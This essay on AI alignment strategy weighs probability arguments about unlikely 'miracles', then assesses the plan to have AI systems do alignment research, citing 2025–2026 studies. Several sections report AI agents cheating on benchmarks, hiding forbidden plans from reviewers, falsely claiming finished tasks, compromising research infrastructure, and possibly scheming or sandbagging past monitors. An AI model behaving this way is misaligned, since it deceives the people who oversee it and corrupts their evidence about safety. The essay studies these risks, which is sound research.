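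Supporters can make the opposite mistake by counting routes. TFD's *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes how slightly generous estimates for many alternatives can make nearly anything look likely. Ten routes at 0.1 each add up to certainty if someone sums them. TFD rarely sees people do the sum, and more often sees them call an argument "disjunctive" and leave the overestimate unstated.

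### "Death With Dignity" and playing to your outs

A person who finds a step at 0.02 in every path she can think of may be tempted to assume that it holds and carry on. Yudkowsky, who had described in 2021 how a miracle would violate his picture of the world, warned against this in a post of 1 April 2022. The post announced that MIRI's new strategy was "Death With Dignity". The title was a joke, but the argument was not. He thought that humanity's chance of surviving AI was close to zero, and that people would find it easier to keep working if they stopped tying their motivation to winning. He proposed that they measure their work by how much it raised the log odds of survival:

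log odds = log₂(*p* / (1 − *p*)),

where *p* is the probability of survival. Each doubling of the odds adds one unit. A project that raises the chance of survival from 0.1 to 0.2 percent therefore earns about as much as one that raises it from 50 to 67 percent. The new scale doesn't change which of two plans is better, because the log odds rise whenever the probability does. It only makes a small improvement look less like nothing.

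He then imagined someone with a clever scheme for saving the world. The objections to it are strong, but if they are right then everybody dies anyway, so that person decides to act as if they were wrong. Yudkowsky replied that people who do this rarely stop at one convenient assumption. They assume away the next unpleasant fact too, and lose count of their assumptions. If each assumption has a probability of 0.1 and they are independent, someone who has made three is planning for a situation with a probability of one in a thousand. He thought that an argument from expected value could justify at most one such assumption, ever.

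Yudkowsky also expected such schemes to do harm, partly because they attract people who dismiss counterarguments and take resources from better work. In his view, if people survive, it will be because they kept planning for the world they believed they were in and were ready when something unexpectedly went well. He didn't think relying entirely on one particular stroke of luck was a way to prepare for luck in general.

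He wrote that a scheme that seems 40 percent likely to work in a complicated, untested field has no chance in real life. This is hard to accept as it stands, because he didn't show how he derived such a large reduction, and it fits badly with his complaint about people who argue any probability down to zero. It would be more useful to add one step to every path, "nothing we failed to think of goes wrong", and estimate its probability honestly.

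Jeffrey Ladish, in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, accepted the strategy but not the mood. In the card game *Magic: The Gathering*, a losing player's "outs" are the cards that could still win her the game. A good player identifies them and plays so that she will win if she draws one, even if that is unlikely. Ladish found this much more motivating than the idea of dying with dignity. He mentioned a leading alignment researcher whose motivation had suffered from Yudkowsky's constant message that every plan would fail.

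Ladish saw that people might use his advice to pick a comfortable assumption, so he distinguished such assumptions from things that must work for humanity to avoid extinction. He thought any successful plan would need several things to go right, and that someone could reasonably work on one of them while doubting that the rest would.

A little algebra supports him. Let *c* be the probability of a condition that every route to the end state needs, for instance that developers use good alignment methods when they have them. Let *a*₁ and *a*₂ be the probabilities that two projects supply the rest of what is needed, given that condition. The projects then have probabilities *c* × *a*₁ and *c* × *a*₂, and their ratio is

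(*c* × *a*₁) / (*c* × *a*₂) = *a*₁ / *a*₂.

The shared condition cancels when someone chooses between these two projects, so it makes no difference whether *c* is 0.9 or 0.01. But if only the first project needs models never to learn to hide their thoughts, the probability that they never do stays inside *a*₁ and counts against that project. The shared condition still matters to anyone who could work on it directly, because raising *c* from 0.1 to 0.2 by persuading developers would double the value of both projects.

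Commenters doubted that people know which conditions every route needs. A card player can often count her outs, but one commenter wanted anyone who adopts Ladish's phrase to imagine somebody screaming at them that they will never know all of theirs. Someone who wrongly believes that delay is the only hope may take risks for it that would look foolish to a person who knew of another route. Ladish answered that he didn't know of any outs, and was working on things that an out might require while hoping that someone would find a good one. This seems sensible, but it means that the algebra applies only to conditions that look necessary in several different accounts of how things could go well.

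### Nineteen possible miracles

Akash and Thomas took a more constructive approach. Akash, who wrote most of their list, found many of the arguments for pessimism compelling but wanted to ask how people might win. Of the 19 entries, four concern new researchers and ideas, nine are ways alignment might turn out easier than expected, and five are reasons people might have more time. In the remaining entry, researchers learn to emulate human brains before anyone builds human-level AI, and copies of alignment researchers then work a thousand times faster. Akash noted that these copies might themselves disempower humanity.

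Akash found it useful to backchain from such miracles to new projects. The advice is to make your own list and ask what would make each miracle more likely or help people notice it in time. In the table below, the first column comes from the 2022 list, and the other columns give examples of what backchaining might suggest.

| Possible miracle | A project for now | An early sign |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents lead developers to spend more on safety | Publish dated, specific predictions of failures, so that developers have a reason to listen to the people who made them | A developer moves staff to safety work after an accident |
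| Alignment carries over when a system suddenly becomes more capable | Give small models sudden gains in ability and measure whether the intended behaviour survives | The behaviour survives changes that researchers expected to break it |
| Developers adopt specific safety recommendations | Write a test with a pass mark and try it out with one company | A company delays a product that failed |
| Computing power stops getting cheaper so quickly | Almost nothing, except planning how to use the extra time | Chip prices fall more slowly for several years |

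A planner can do much more about some rows than others. Nobody in alignment can slow chip improvement, so that miracle is only worth watching for. The recommendations depend on work that a few people could begin this month. OpenAI has already held back a model because of its own tests, so that row hardly counts as a miracle any more. Predictions of accidents would be useful even if the hoped-for reaction never came, because people could use them to see whose picture of the risk was accurate.

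Working backward from a miracle to a research project gives no reason to expect the miracle. The project still needs its own path to a solution, with the miracle listed as a step and given an honest probability.

### The objection to the word

Akash had doubts about the word "miracle" because it suggested a chance below 1 percent and an attitude of waiting and hoping. Akash considered "Reasons for Hope" and "Possible Victory Conditions" instead, but neither seemed to convey how hard things looked. One entry is that existing tools turn out to be enough, and the authors admitted that only someone very pessimistic about current research would call that a miracle.

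A reader of the list went further and said that nobody has a model of AI's future good enough for departures from it to count as violations. A participant in *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* had a similar doubt about the "mainline", the course of events that someone considers most likely. The participant thought a mainline was rarely a good way to describe probabilities about the future, and that neat stories which fit everything usually fail unless they are written in hindsight. Opinions differed widely even within MIRI, where five researchers who answered a survey about a year before the "Death With Dignity" post gave probabilities of disaster from 66 to 98 percent.

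The objection is good when someone uses "miracle" to tell other people what cannot happen, but weaker when someone uses the word for a gap in their own plan. If a researcher cannot say why she expects a step in her plan to hold, she has found a problem with the plan, whether or not her picture of the world is any good. Being unsure of that picture doesn't make the step likely either. Yudkowsky compared this to rocketry, where being badly wrong about the engineering usually makes the rocket explode sooner and rarely makes it use half the expected fuel.

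For most purposes, a number and a reason are better than the word "plausible". People can discuss an estimate like "I give this 3 percent, because two of the five experiments so far pointed this way", and two people who expect different futures can both use it.

### Long shots and unlikely worlds

Later in 2022, a MIRI staff member distinguished two kinds of research in a comment on an old MIRI document about what a responsible AI project would need. The first kind is unlikely to succeed, but success would help a lot in the world as one expects it to be. The second is more likely to succeed but helps only if conditions turn out better than expected, for instance if alignment carries over to new situations as well as abilities do. The staff member wanted some effort on both but thought nearly the whole field was doing the second kind.

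A long shot and a safer project can look equally likely to succeed. Suppose, with invented figures, that the long shot has a 5% chance of success in a world that is 90% likely, while the safer project has a 90% chance of success in a world that is 5% likely. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 4.5% for each project, but there are still reasons to prefer the long shot.

Researchers working on a long shot find out when it fails. If the safer project depends on alignment being easy, its researchers may get no such warning, because it will usually produce good results on present models whether or not alignment is easy. They may also be contributing less than it appears, because if alignment is easy, other people would probably have solved the problem without them. And someone who has made one optimistic assumption will find it easier to make the next.

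These reasons are weaker for someone who thinks the kind world is fairly likely. She may reply that her work assumes the most probable world and that MIRI's does not.

### When one unlikely assumption is acceptable

Suppose that a project depends on an assumption with probability *a*. If the assumption holds, the project adds *g* to the chance of reaching the end state. If it doesn't, the project lowers that chance by *h*. The expected gain is

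*a* × *g* − (1 − *a*) × *h*,

and the bet is worth making if this is more than the same people could add through their best alternative.

Suppose a project depends on an assumption that has a 0.05 probability of being true. If the project would gain ten percentage points when the assumption holds and do no harm when it fails, its expected value is half a point. That is better than ordinary work by the same team if the ordinary work would add 0.2 points. If the project also needs a second, independent assumption with a probability of 0.05, its expected value falls to 0.025 points, an eighth of what ordinary work would add. If it needs only the first assumption but does one percentage point of harm when that assumption is false, perhaps by giving developers false confidence, the expected result is a loss of 0.45 points.

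A researcher can reasonably rely on an unlikely assumption if she states it, includes its probability when estimating the project's value, counts the harm the project would do if the assumption is false, and still finds the project better than her alternatives. She has to redo this calculation for each further assumption, and the result will usually favor the alternatives. If she can't estimate an assumption's probability even roughly, she can't do the calculation, and should look for a quick test before committing years to the project. She should also decide in advance what result would make her give up, because after two years of work most results will look encouraging.

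A field can rely on more unlikely assumptions than a single plan can. If ten teams each rely on a different, independent assumption that has a 5 percent chance of being right, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. A team that needs all ten to be right has practically no chance. This is a good argument for funding a variety of long shots, provided the teams really are making different bets.

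The lie-detector team could apply the rule to its own gap. It might estimate a 5 percent chance that accuracy stops falling on harder statements. A funder can assess that bet if the team states the figure in the grant application and spends the first three months on the harder statements. The team would be relying on a miracle if it left the figure out and spent all three years of the grant on easy statements.

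## A worked test: having AI systems do the alignment research

Several AI laboratories plan to build AI systems that can do alignment research and have them do most of what remains. AXRP's *24* (2023), a podcast interview with Jan Leike, describes an early version of this plan. OpenAI had just set up a "Superalignment" team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever to build a trustworthy AI alignment researcher of about human level and use it to solve the rest of the problem within four years. Leike has since taken the idea to Anthropic. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives March 2028 as the target for an automated AI researcher, which the company says could also work on safety.

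### The case for the plan

In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike argues that a human-level AI researcher would be much easier to align than a superintelligence, because his staff, who work on alignment themselves, could still read and understand what it was doing. If people can work out how to align superintelligence, a system as good as they are can too. He expects such a system to arrive through many small improvements to existing models, which would let developers improve their safeguards along the way. He also notes that some fairly simple additions to Claude's training data recently brought one kind of misbehaviour by models acting as agents down to roughly zero on Anthropic's tests.

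Joe Carlsmith makes the argument more formally in his 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* He borrows Leike's term "alignment MVP" (from "minimum viable product") for an AI that safely does all the thinking involved in alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. An aligned superintelligence would meet that description, so building an alignment MVP can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence. If people could build an aligned superintelligence alone, they could also build an alignment MVP, and would then have fast, plentiful help with the rest. If they couldn't do it alone, they might still succeed with that help.

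The argument shows that the detour is possible whenever the direct route is, but not that it is quicker. Carlsmith thinks it probably is, but if little research remains, building an AI to do it could take longer than doing it directly. The argument also leaves out the case where people wrongly believe they have built an alignment MVP. They would then trust its work on the next system, and might be worse off than if they had admitted they were stuck.

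### The path and its load-bearing steps

Take the same end state as the lie-detector team: developers run aligned superintelligence, and nobody runs an unaligned one. The plan then needs the following:

1. *Capable systems.* AI systems can do alignment research as well as the best human experts, and can do it before any system is able to take control from people.
2. *Trustworthy systems.* They try to do the research well, and neither sabotage it nor hold back their best work.
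3. *Output that people can judge.* Researchers can tell sound results from unsound ones, including the final conclusion that the next system is safe.
4. *Enough time and computing power.* Developers give the research both before they build something they cannot control.
5. *A solution within reach.* Researchers of this standard, human or artificial, are able to find a way to align superintelligence.
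6. *Adoption.* Every developer that could build superintelligence uses the result.

Written with the marks for necessary and alternative conditions, this becomes

*capable* AND (*trustworthy* OR *judged*) AND *time and computing power* AND *within reach* AND *adopted*.

All four conditions outside the brackets are necessary, but the two inside can partly substitute for each other. Carlsmith distinguishes between evaluating a piece of work and evaluating the process that produced it. A reader who can check every line of a proof doesn't need to trust its author, and a reader with good reason to trust the author can check less. So researchers could in principle get useful work out of a system that was plotting against them, provided they could check all the work and keep the system confined. Carlsmith considers this option but says it should scare people and be temporary at most.

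The OR is also weaker than it looks. People learn whether to trust a system mostly from work they can check, and even a perfectly honest system can make mistakes that nobody notices. Research that people cannot check therefore also depends on the system being trustworthy, and that has to include good judgement as well as honesty.

A laboratory that has built an alignment MVP still needs time, computing power, a solution that the MVP can find, and rivals who adopt that solution. It must also have solved a good part of the alignment problem already, since it can safely rely on a system as clever as its own experts. Carlsmith expects superintelligence to bring extra difficulties, so he considers the MVP an easier target. But he notes that the plan may be circular. If building the MVP takes a great deal of AI help with alignment research, that help has to come from systems that are not yet MVPs.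 Anyone defending the plan should say which research people will finish before they hand over the rest.

### Can AI systems do the research?

Carlsmith expects any AI capable of taking over to be capable of expert alignment research too, so at some point somebody will probably have a system with that ability. Getting the system to use it could be hard, because alignment is a young field with few examples of excellent work to train on and few experts to give feedback. Automating any job also takes a lot of tedious work on tools and training, which he calls "shlep", and a laboratory may not bother to do it.

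In the most encouraging experiment so far, the systems worked on well-defined problems. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, asked agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and jailbreaks (complying with a disguised harmful request). Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They surveyed the literature, read one another's results, and proposed and tried training methods. Each attempt used about half an hour of training on one processor.

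A separate program scored each trained model on three to five public benchmarks. For each one it calculated how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

A model that went from 0.6 to 0.8 would have closed half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions, so a method that left even one benchmark unimproved got zero. The program also rejected methods that made the model clearly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

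For all ten failures, the top method beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains also held on models up to 4.7 times larger, and mostly held when an AI auditor tried to provoke the misbehaviour in conversation. When the agents optimised only one benchmark, their methods did not generalise. The success therefore depended on people having already built several good tests of each failure.

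Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, who averaged 2.5 years of experience and had up to eight hours each. The ideas covered seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking an average of 6.4 hours to do so. But the researchers never saw how their ideas performed and could not revise them, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Taking the best of many noisy scores exaggerates how good the winner is. Chen and colleagues therefore do not call this a direct comparison. In a second test, which is easier to interpret, 30 runs that started from a human idea did about as well as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction.

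Another trial came closer to what the plan requires, because a weaker model helped align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, its best attempt used about 2,400 examples and scored 65 percent on alignment, compared with 72 percent for the released model. But the early version had already received some training relevant to alignment, and the score came from the same kind of audit that Sonnet 5 was working to improve.

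These results support the capability step for failures that somebody has already named and measured. Agents did much worse when they had to decide what to measure. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was how the personas of language models are structured and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that works on tables meets data unlike its training data. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and credits for processors. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agent's two papers and scored them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

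The agents did all the engineering, which most of the collaborators surveyed beforehand had not expected. They fixed broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. But they failed at deciding which experiments were worth running. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Their AI reviewer never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the objections human reviewers later made, but listed the fatal ones alongside trivial ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats.

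Two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers had their own preferred answers to the questions and knew that an AI had written the work. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and saw nearly all the same failures. They and Chen's team both used Claude Opus 4.8 for their main experiments, so a difference between models cannot explain the contrast. The obvious explanation is that only one of the tasks came with a score to improve. Stronger models have appeared since, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of them.

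The laboratories publish their own figures, which outsiders have not checked. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every human workday. But people had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote.

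Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90 percent of the company's code, according to The Decoder. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June, cites a public benchmark in which models try to reproduce published results from the original code and data. The success rate rose from about 20 percent in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later.

All of this fits the two experiments. Agents are doing a growing share of the work that somebody else has specified. But the figures don't separate alignment research from the laboratories' other work, and an agent-workday counts the same whether or not anyone learned anything from the experiment.

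### Can people judge the output?

Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In some work, such as Chen's experiment, they check whether a number goes up or down. In what Carlsmith calls normal science, they have to interpret experiments, but they can test an interpretation's predictions with further experiments. When they evaluate conceptual research, such as a new account of how AI could go wrong or a judgment of a whole safety case, people have little to go on beyond thinking and arguing. Humanity has a good record of evaluating normal science and a poor one with philosophy and futurism, so Carlsmith is hopeful about automating experimental alignment research and more worried about the conceptual kind. Where evaluation is weak, an AI system may cheat, tell its reviewers what they want to hear, or produce work they don't know how to judge.

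Kirgis's reviewers easily recognised bad research, but this only mildly supports this step because the papers were confusing and obviously weak. A polished paper with a mistake that nobody finds is a greater danger to the plan.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that such mistakes could be disastrous even if every AI system doing the research is honest. At some point the developer has to estimate the probability that its next system is secretly pursuing goals of its own. It can't measure this directly, because that would mean giving the system a real chance to do serious harm. It has to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and probes, and decide how relevant each result is and how to combine them.

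The adding up can go badly wrong even when each result is correct. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer starts out 80 percent confident that a system is safe, which is odds of 4 to 1. Ten studies each find a pattern that is three times as likely if the system is safe. If the studies are independent, the odds become

4 × 3¹⁰ ≈ 236,000 to 1.

If all ten studies rest on the same assumption about how the system would behave when nobody is testing it, they may provide little more evidence than one study. The odds that the system is safe are then 12 to 1, so there is nearly an 8 percent chance that it is dangerous. A developer who misjudged how the studies were related would release it with great confidence.

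People make this mistake as well, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect worse from AI systems. Training a system to win human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. AI systems also make mistakes that a person would not, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" where the model under test can see it. And copies of one model tend to share blind spots. Chen's results hint at this, since 98 percent of the methods the agents tried against sycophancy used the same basic technique. The agents had picked it up from the published literature, though, so human researchers might have relied on it just as heavily.

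In most sciences, later work exposes such errors. Physicists gave up the luminiferous aether, the supposed medium for light, after contrary experimental results and a better theory. But a developer that wrongly concludes that a powerful system is safe may not get the chance to correct the mistake.

Carlsmith replies that poor evaluation also makes it harder to automate capabilities research and other sciences, so companies have strong commercial reasons to improve evaluation. He also argues that developers could begin with research they can check and use it to improve their methods for checking the rest. Thousands of automated experiments on oversight, interpretability and how models generalise might make conceptual work much easier to judge.

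This second reply explains how the step could work, but the early results are discouraging. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike reports that his team spent a good part of 2025 trying to improve oversight of "hard fuzzy tasks", which have no clear standard of success. The team made little progress and was not sure why.

### Can people trust the systems?

A system that schemes might sabotage alignment research or deliberately do it badly. In 2025, Carlsmith thought it quite unlikely that the models of the time were scheming, and hoped that the first systems able to do expert research would resemble them. If they don't, developers could try to detect and prevent scheming, or do the research with systems that have only limited, short-term goals.

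In Chen's experiment, a monitor detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. Most of the others involved imitating a benchmark in the training data or disguising a forbidden plan from the reviewer. No cheating attempt became a reported result. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating of this kind, and their agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them.

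Other evidence is less reassuring. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45 percent of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed such a task in 29 percent of samples. In July 2026, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service it used to train models after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure.

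So developers can catch some careless cheating when they look for it. Chen and colleagues say their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. The same model, Claude Opus 4.8, did the research and judged the suspected cheating. None of these results could distinguish an honest AI researcher from one that is scheming and willing to wait.

### Time, computing power and adoption

Carlsmith thinks that even with an alignment MVP, trying to finish the research in the middle of an explosion in AI capabilities would be extremely dangerous. He says developers need to slow down enough to make time for the work, and then fund it. Transformer reports that Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, believes the risk depends heavily on how hard people try, and that political will for international coordination and serious investment in safety could reduce it to 7 percent.

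Chen's agents could test so many ideas because each attempt needed only half an hour of training. But some failures may appear only after a model has worked on its own for days. In 48 hours, an agent can run at most 96 half-hour trials, but only one two-day trial. Chen and colleagues therefore worry that alignment research will improve more slowly than capabilities research, where feedback is easier to get.

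Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist has called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. In the week after it restricted work on its Astra model in August, the computing power that Astra-class models used in the training runs OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2 percent, but increases for other models offset about 85 percent of that drop. Restricting one model will not give alignment research more time or more processors unless somebody reserves them for that research.

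Hardly any of the 2026 evidence concerns adoption. Chen's methods are inexpensive and largely preserve the abilities the team measured, so a rival would have little reason to reject them. A method that made a model slower or less capable would be much harder to spread, and nobody yet knows which kind of method aligning superintelligence will require.

### Is alignment mostly ordinary machine-learning research?

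People who accept all these results can still disagree about the plan, because they differ on how much of alignment consists of the engineering and experiments that AI systems already do well.

Leike thinks it is a great deal. In *Alignment is not solved* he writes that decisions requiring research taste take up only a very small part of his team's time. If AI systems did all the engineering and people kept the rest, the team would still get far more done. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, shows how much more. If a fraction *f* of the work becomes *s* times faster, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

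1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f* / *s*).

When *s* is very large, this is close to 1 / (1 − *f*). Research can go ten times as fast if engineering takes 90 percent of the time, but only twice as fast if it takes half. The Decoder applies the same law to Anthropic, where human review of code has already become the bottleneck.

One objection is that hours are a poor measure of importance. Choosing what to measure and deciding what the results mean may take an afternoon, but if those decisions are wrong, the next month of experiments is worthless. A reader who replied to Leike added that people can't easily keep these decisions for themselves, because they are mixed in with the rest of the work. An agent writing an evaluation also decides what to plot and which odd results to mention. If people have to check all of that, they can hand over a smaller fraction of the work than the hours suggest.

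Other critics say that superintelligence requires a deep theory of minds and values, which experiments on today's models won't provide. They compare this to rocket engineers' need to understand the forces involved. Carlsmith answers that engineers gained most of their understanding of rockets from ideas that experiments could test. He expects the whole path to safe superintelligence to require some conceptual work that experiments cannot settle, but he is "cautiously optimistic" that an alignment MVP won't need major advances of that kind. Someone who, like Soares, expects alignment to break down when a system suddenly becomes more capable has little reason to share this optimism.

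Leike suggests letting systems that lack taste try many things, then filtering the findings and replicating the best ones. Chen's agents did roughly this, and it worked because the findings could be filtered using benchmarks. Kirgis's agents also ran hundreds of experiments, but had no reliable way to filter the results. So ordinary machine-learning research is probably a large part of the work, and may be enough to reduce the failures that people can already measure. But nobody has shown that doing more of it makes up for the lack of a standard for success.

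The lie-detector team would face the same limit. The team could ask agents to improve its probe on difficult mathematics with known answers, and the agents might well do better than the four researchers. But for statements that nobody can check, the agents would have no score to improve.

### A verdict on each step

No step in this plan is a miracle to someone who shares Leike's picture, because they can give a reason to expect each one, and several can be tested today. But judging the output is a miracle to anyone who accepts the argument of Bowkis and colleagues, until a better method of oversight appears.

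- *Capable systems: partly there.* AI systems can do well-specified alignment work but have not managed an open-ended project. The verdict would change if the original authors accepted most of the papers in a larger set of shadow evaluations (Kirgis's method) on alignment questions.
- *Trustworthy systems: open.* Monitors catch some careless cheating, and there is no good test for patient scheming. It would help if outside auditors could reliably pick out models that another team had secretly trained to sabotage research. Catching a laboratory's own model in deliberate sabotage of safety work would count heavily against the plan.
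- *Output that people can judge: good where benchmarks exist, and otherwise the weakest step.* To test it, someone could plant subtle errors in AI-written research, including shared assumptions that run through several papers. If reviewers with AI help found nearly all of them, the step would look much stronger.
- *Enough time and computing power: doubtful, though people can change it.* A two-week pause is a small precedent. A better sign would be a leading developer that delayed a more capable system for months because the alignment research was not ready, and moved the spare processors to that research.
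- *A solution within reach: unknown.* None of the 2026 results tells us much about it. A method that kept working, unchanged, through several large jumps in capability would be a reason for hope. If every new generation needed a different repair, that would point the other way.
- *Adoption: likely for cheap methods and untested for expensive ones.* This would change if a competitor, without a law to force it, took up a safety method that made its best model noticeably less capable.

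## Using a roadmap to forecast which present work will matter

A roadmap lists possible paths to a solution, so a researcher can see how many of them need the result she has in mind. One path is to have AI systems do the alignment research. If she doubts that people could judge their output, she will want her project to be useful on another path too. She can also use the roadmap to guess whether anyone will still want her result by the time she has it.

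### Drawing several paths on one page

Two to five paths are enough to start with, preferably from people who disagree. To combine them:

1. *Merge entries that describe the same result.* One finished product should satisfy both. "Interpretability" appears on many paths, but a tool that catches lies is a different result from a full account of what a model wants.
2. *Draw an arrow from each result to whatever depends on it.* The AND and OR marks on the separate paths carry over.
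3. *Date each result by an event.* "Before developers use a model whose work their staff cannot check" stays right if that model comes early, while "by 2029" might not.
4. *Write down who will produce each result if the planner does nothing.*

People tend to skip the last of these. John Wentworth complained, in the discussion of his 2022 update to *The Plan*, a yearly account of his alignment strategy, that people often make plans for a "we" that will not follow them. He treats only his own actions as under his control, and relies on others only for things he expects them to do anyway.

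For the lie-detector team, part of an invented roadmap might look like this:

| Result | Lasting solution | Safe handover to AI researchers | More time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test models with hidden faults that researchers know about | Necessary | Necessary | Helpful |
| A repair method for deceptive models | Necessary | Necessary | Irrelevant |
| A formal theory of alignment | Necessary | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |
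| Devices that check what data centres are running | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Necessary |
| Two more points of accuracy on easy statements | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |

A result that many paths need is usually the safest choice, because it stays useful even if the planner has guessed the wrong path. The first row has some support from practice. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic lists nine kinds of work that he thinks the hard parts of alignment require. One is building "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately misalign in known ways. Three other entries on his list rely on these models: interpretability, the science of how training generalises, and training methods that have to work the first time. He adds that model organisms can provide evidence that the hard problems are real, which would help convince the rest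 of the world to invest.

Wentworth chooses his work in much the same way. In the 2023 version of *The Plan*, he treats different plans as possible trajectories and aims at "robust" bottlenecks, which many plans run into. The weakness of this method is that one person's five paths may all contain the same mistake. If she believes that some concept is the key to alignment, she will include it in every path she draws, so the paths should come from people who disagree.

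A result that only one path needs can still be the better choice if that path is likely to matter and hardly anyone is working on it.

The last row of the table gives an example of work that other developments will make obsolete. The team will have to retrain its probe for the next model, and the old probe's accuracy will no longer matter. Work can also lose its value because a stronger model does it in an afternoon, or because a company does it to improve a product. Sometimes a finding remains true but stops mattering. In the discussion of his 2024 update to *The Plan*, Wentworth gave the example of moving from a model that predicts text to a much larger one that in effect simulates a whole society of people talking. What researchers learned about the first model might still hold for the second, but the relation between the words and their effects in the world would have changed.

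Hubinger strongly supports automating alignment research but thinks people should keep working on the hard problems themselves, instead of waiting on the assumption that automated researchers will overtake all present work. Otherwise they won't know what they are building the automated researchers to do, or how to tell whether they are doing it well.

### A formula for relevance

The chance that a project changes the outcome is roughly

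Σ P(scenario) × P(done in time) × P(needed) × (1 − P(others do it anyway)),

where the sum runs over the scenarios that the planner thinks possible.

*Done in time* means that the team produces the result before anyone has to use it. *Needed* is the probability that, in the given scenario, people reach the end state with the result and fail without it. A result doesn't count if people would have succeeded without it or failed even with it. The final factor removes the cases in which somebody else would have produced the same result.

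Take two projects. Project A is a better way to train away a kind of misbehaviour that people can already detect. Project B is a training method that developers could trust even when they cannot check the result. All the figures are invented:

| Project | Done in time | Others do it anyway | Needed if alignment is easy | Needed if middling | Needed if hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
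| B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

Suppose that the easy, middling and hard scenarios have probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Then

A: 0.8 × 0.3 × (0.4 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.05) = 0.24 × 0.33 ≈ 0.079

B: 0.1 × 0.9 × (0.4 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.09 × 0.32 ≈ 0.029.

The bracketed terms are almost equal, so people need the two results about equally often. Project A ranks higher because its team is eight times as likely to finish, which more than makes up for the competition.

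Now give the scenarios probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, and change nothing else:

A: 0.24 × 0.165 ≈ 0.040

B: 0.09 × 0.695 ≈ 0.063.

The order of A and B reverses, although neither team has learned anything about its own project. If the easy and middling scenarios stay equally likely, the order changes when the probability of the hard scenario reaches about 54 percent. Two people who disagree about A and B can therefore check whether they disagree about the projects or only about how hard alignment is.

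I would not trust the second digit of any of these totals. Some of the inputs are little better than guesses, and changing one can change the ordering. If project B had a 0.3 chance of finishing in time, for example, its total in the first calculation would be 0.086, slightly more than A's. I would have some confidence in an ordering that stays the same when the least certain input is doubled or halved.

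The formula is also a simplification. If a team is less likely to finish in a world where alignment is hard, *done in time* needs a separate value for each scenario. If other people would produce the result a year later, the project has gained a year, so only duplicates that arrive in time should count as "anyway". The formula also leaves out harm, which the planner has to subtract.

### Olah's scale of difficulty

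"Easy" and "hard" are too vague to put probabilities on. Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, drew a graph that many people use to make them more definite. It compares alignment with other achievements, in five grades: trivial, the steam engine, the Apollo moon programme, P vs NP, and impossible. (P vs NP is a question in theoretical computer science that nobody has settled in more than fifty years.)

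Hubinger says alignment is trivial, or about as hard as the steam engine, if developers only have to train away bad behaviour that they can easily detect. He expects them to manage that, though they could still fail. He thinks it remains very possible that alignment is as hard as Apollo, and is somewhat sceptical that it is as hard as P vs NP. In the example above, the easy scenario would cover the two lowest grades of difficulty, the middling one Apollo, and the hard one P vs NP. If alignment is impossible, neither project is useful, and the most valuable research is whatever would persuade people to stop.

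The obvious evidence about which scenario is true is how well present models behave, and Hubinger considers them pretty well aligned. He doesn't think this rules out the Apollo grade, because staff can still check what these models do. If present models are about equally likely to behave well in an easy world and an Apollo world, their good behaviour shouldn't change anyone's view of which world is more likely.

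The scale is also ambiguous, because it can measure either the total effort that alignment takes or the kind of difficulty involved. These can differ, since a problem might need thousands of engineers even if they get clear feedback at every stage. The kind of difficulty matters more for choosing between projects A and B, because B is for a world in which clear feedback is no longer available.

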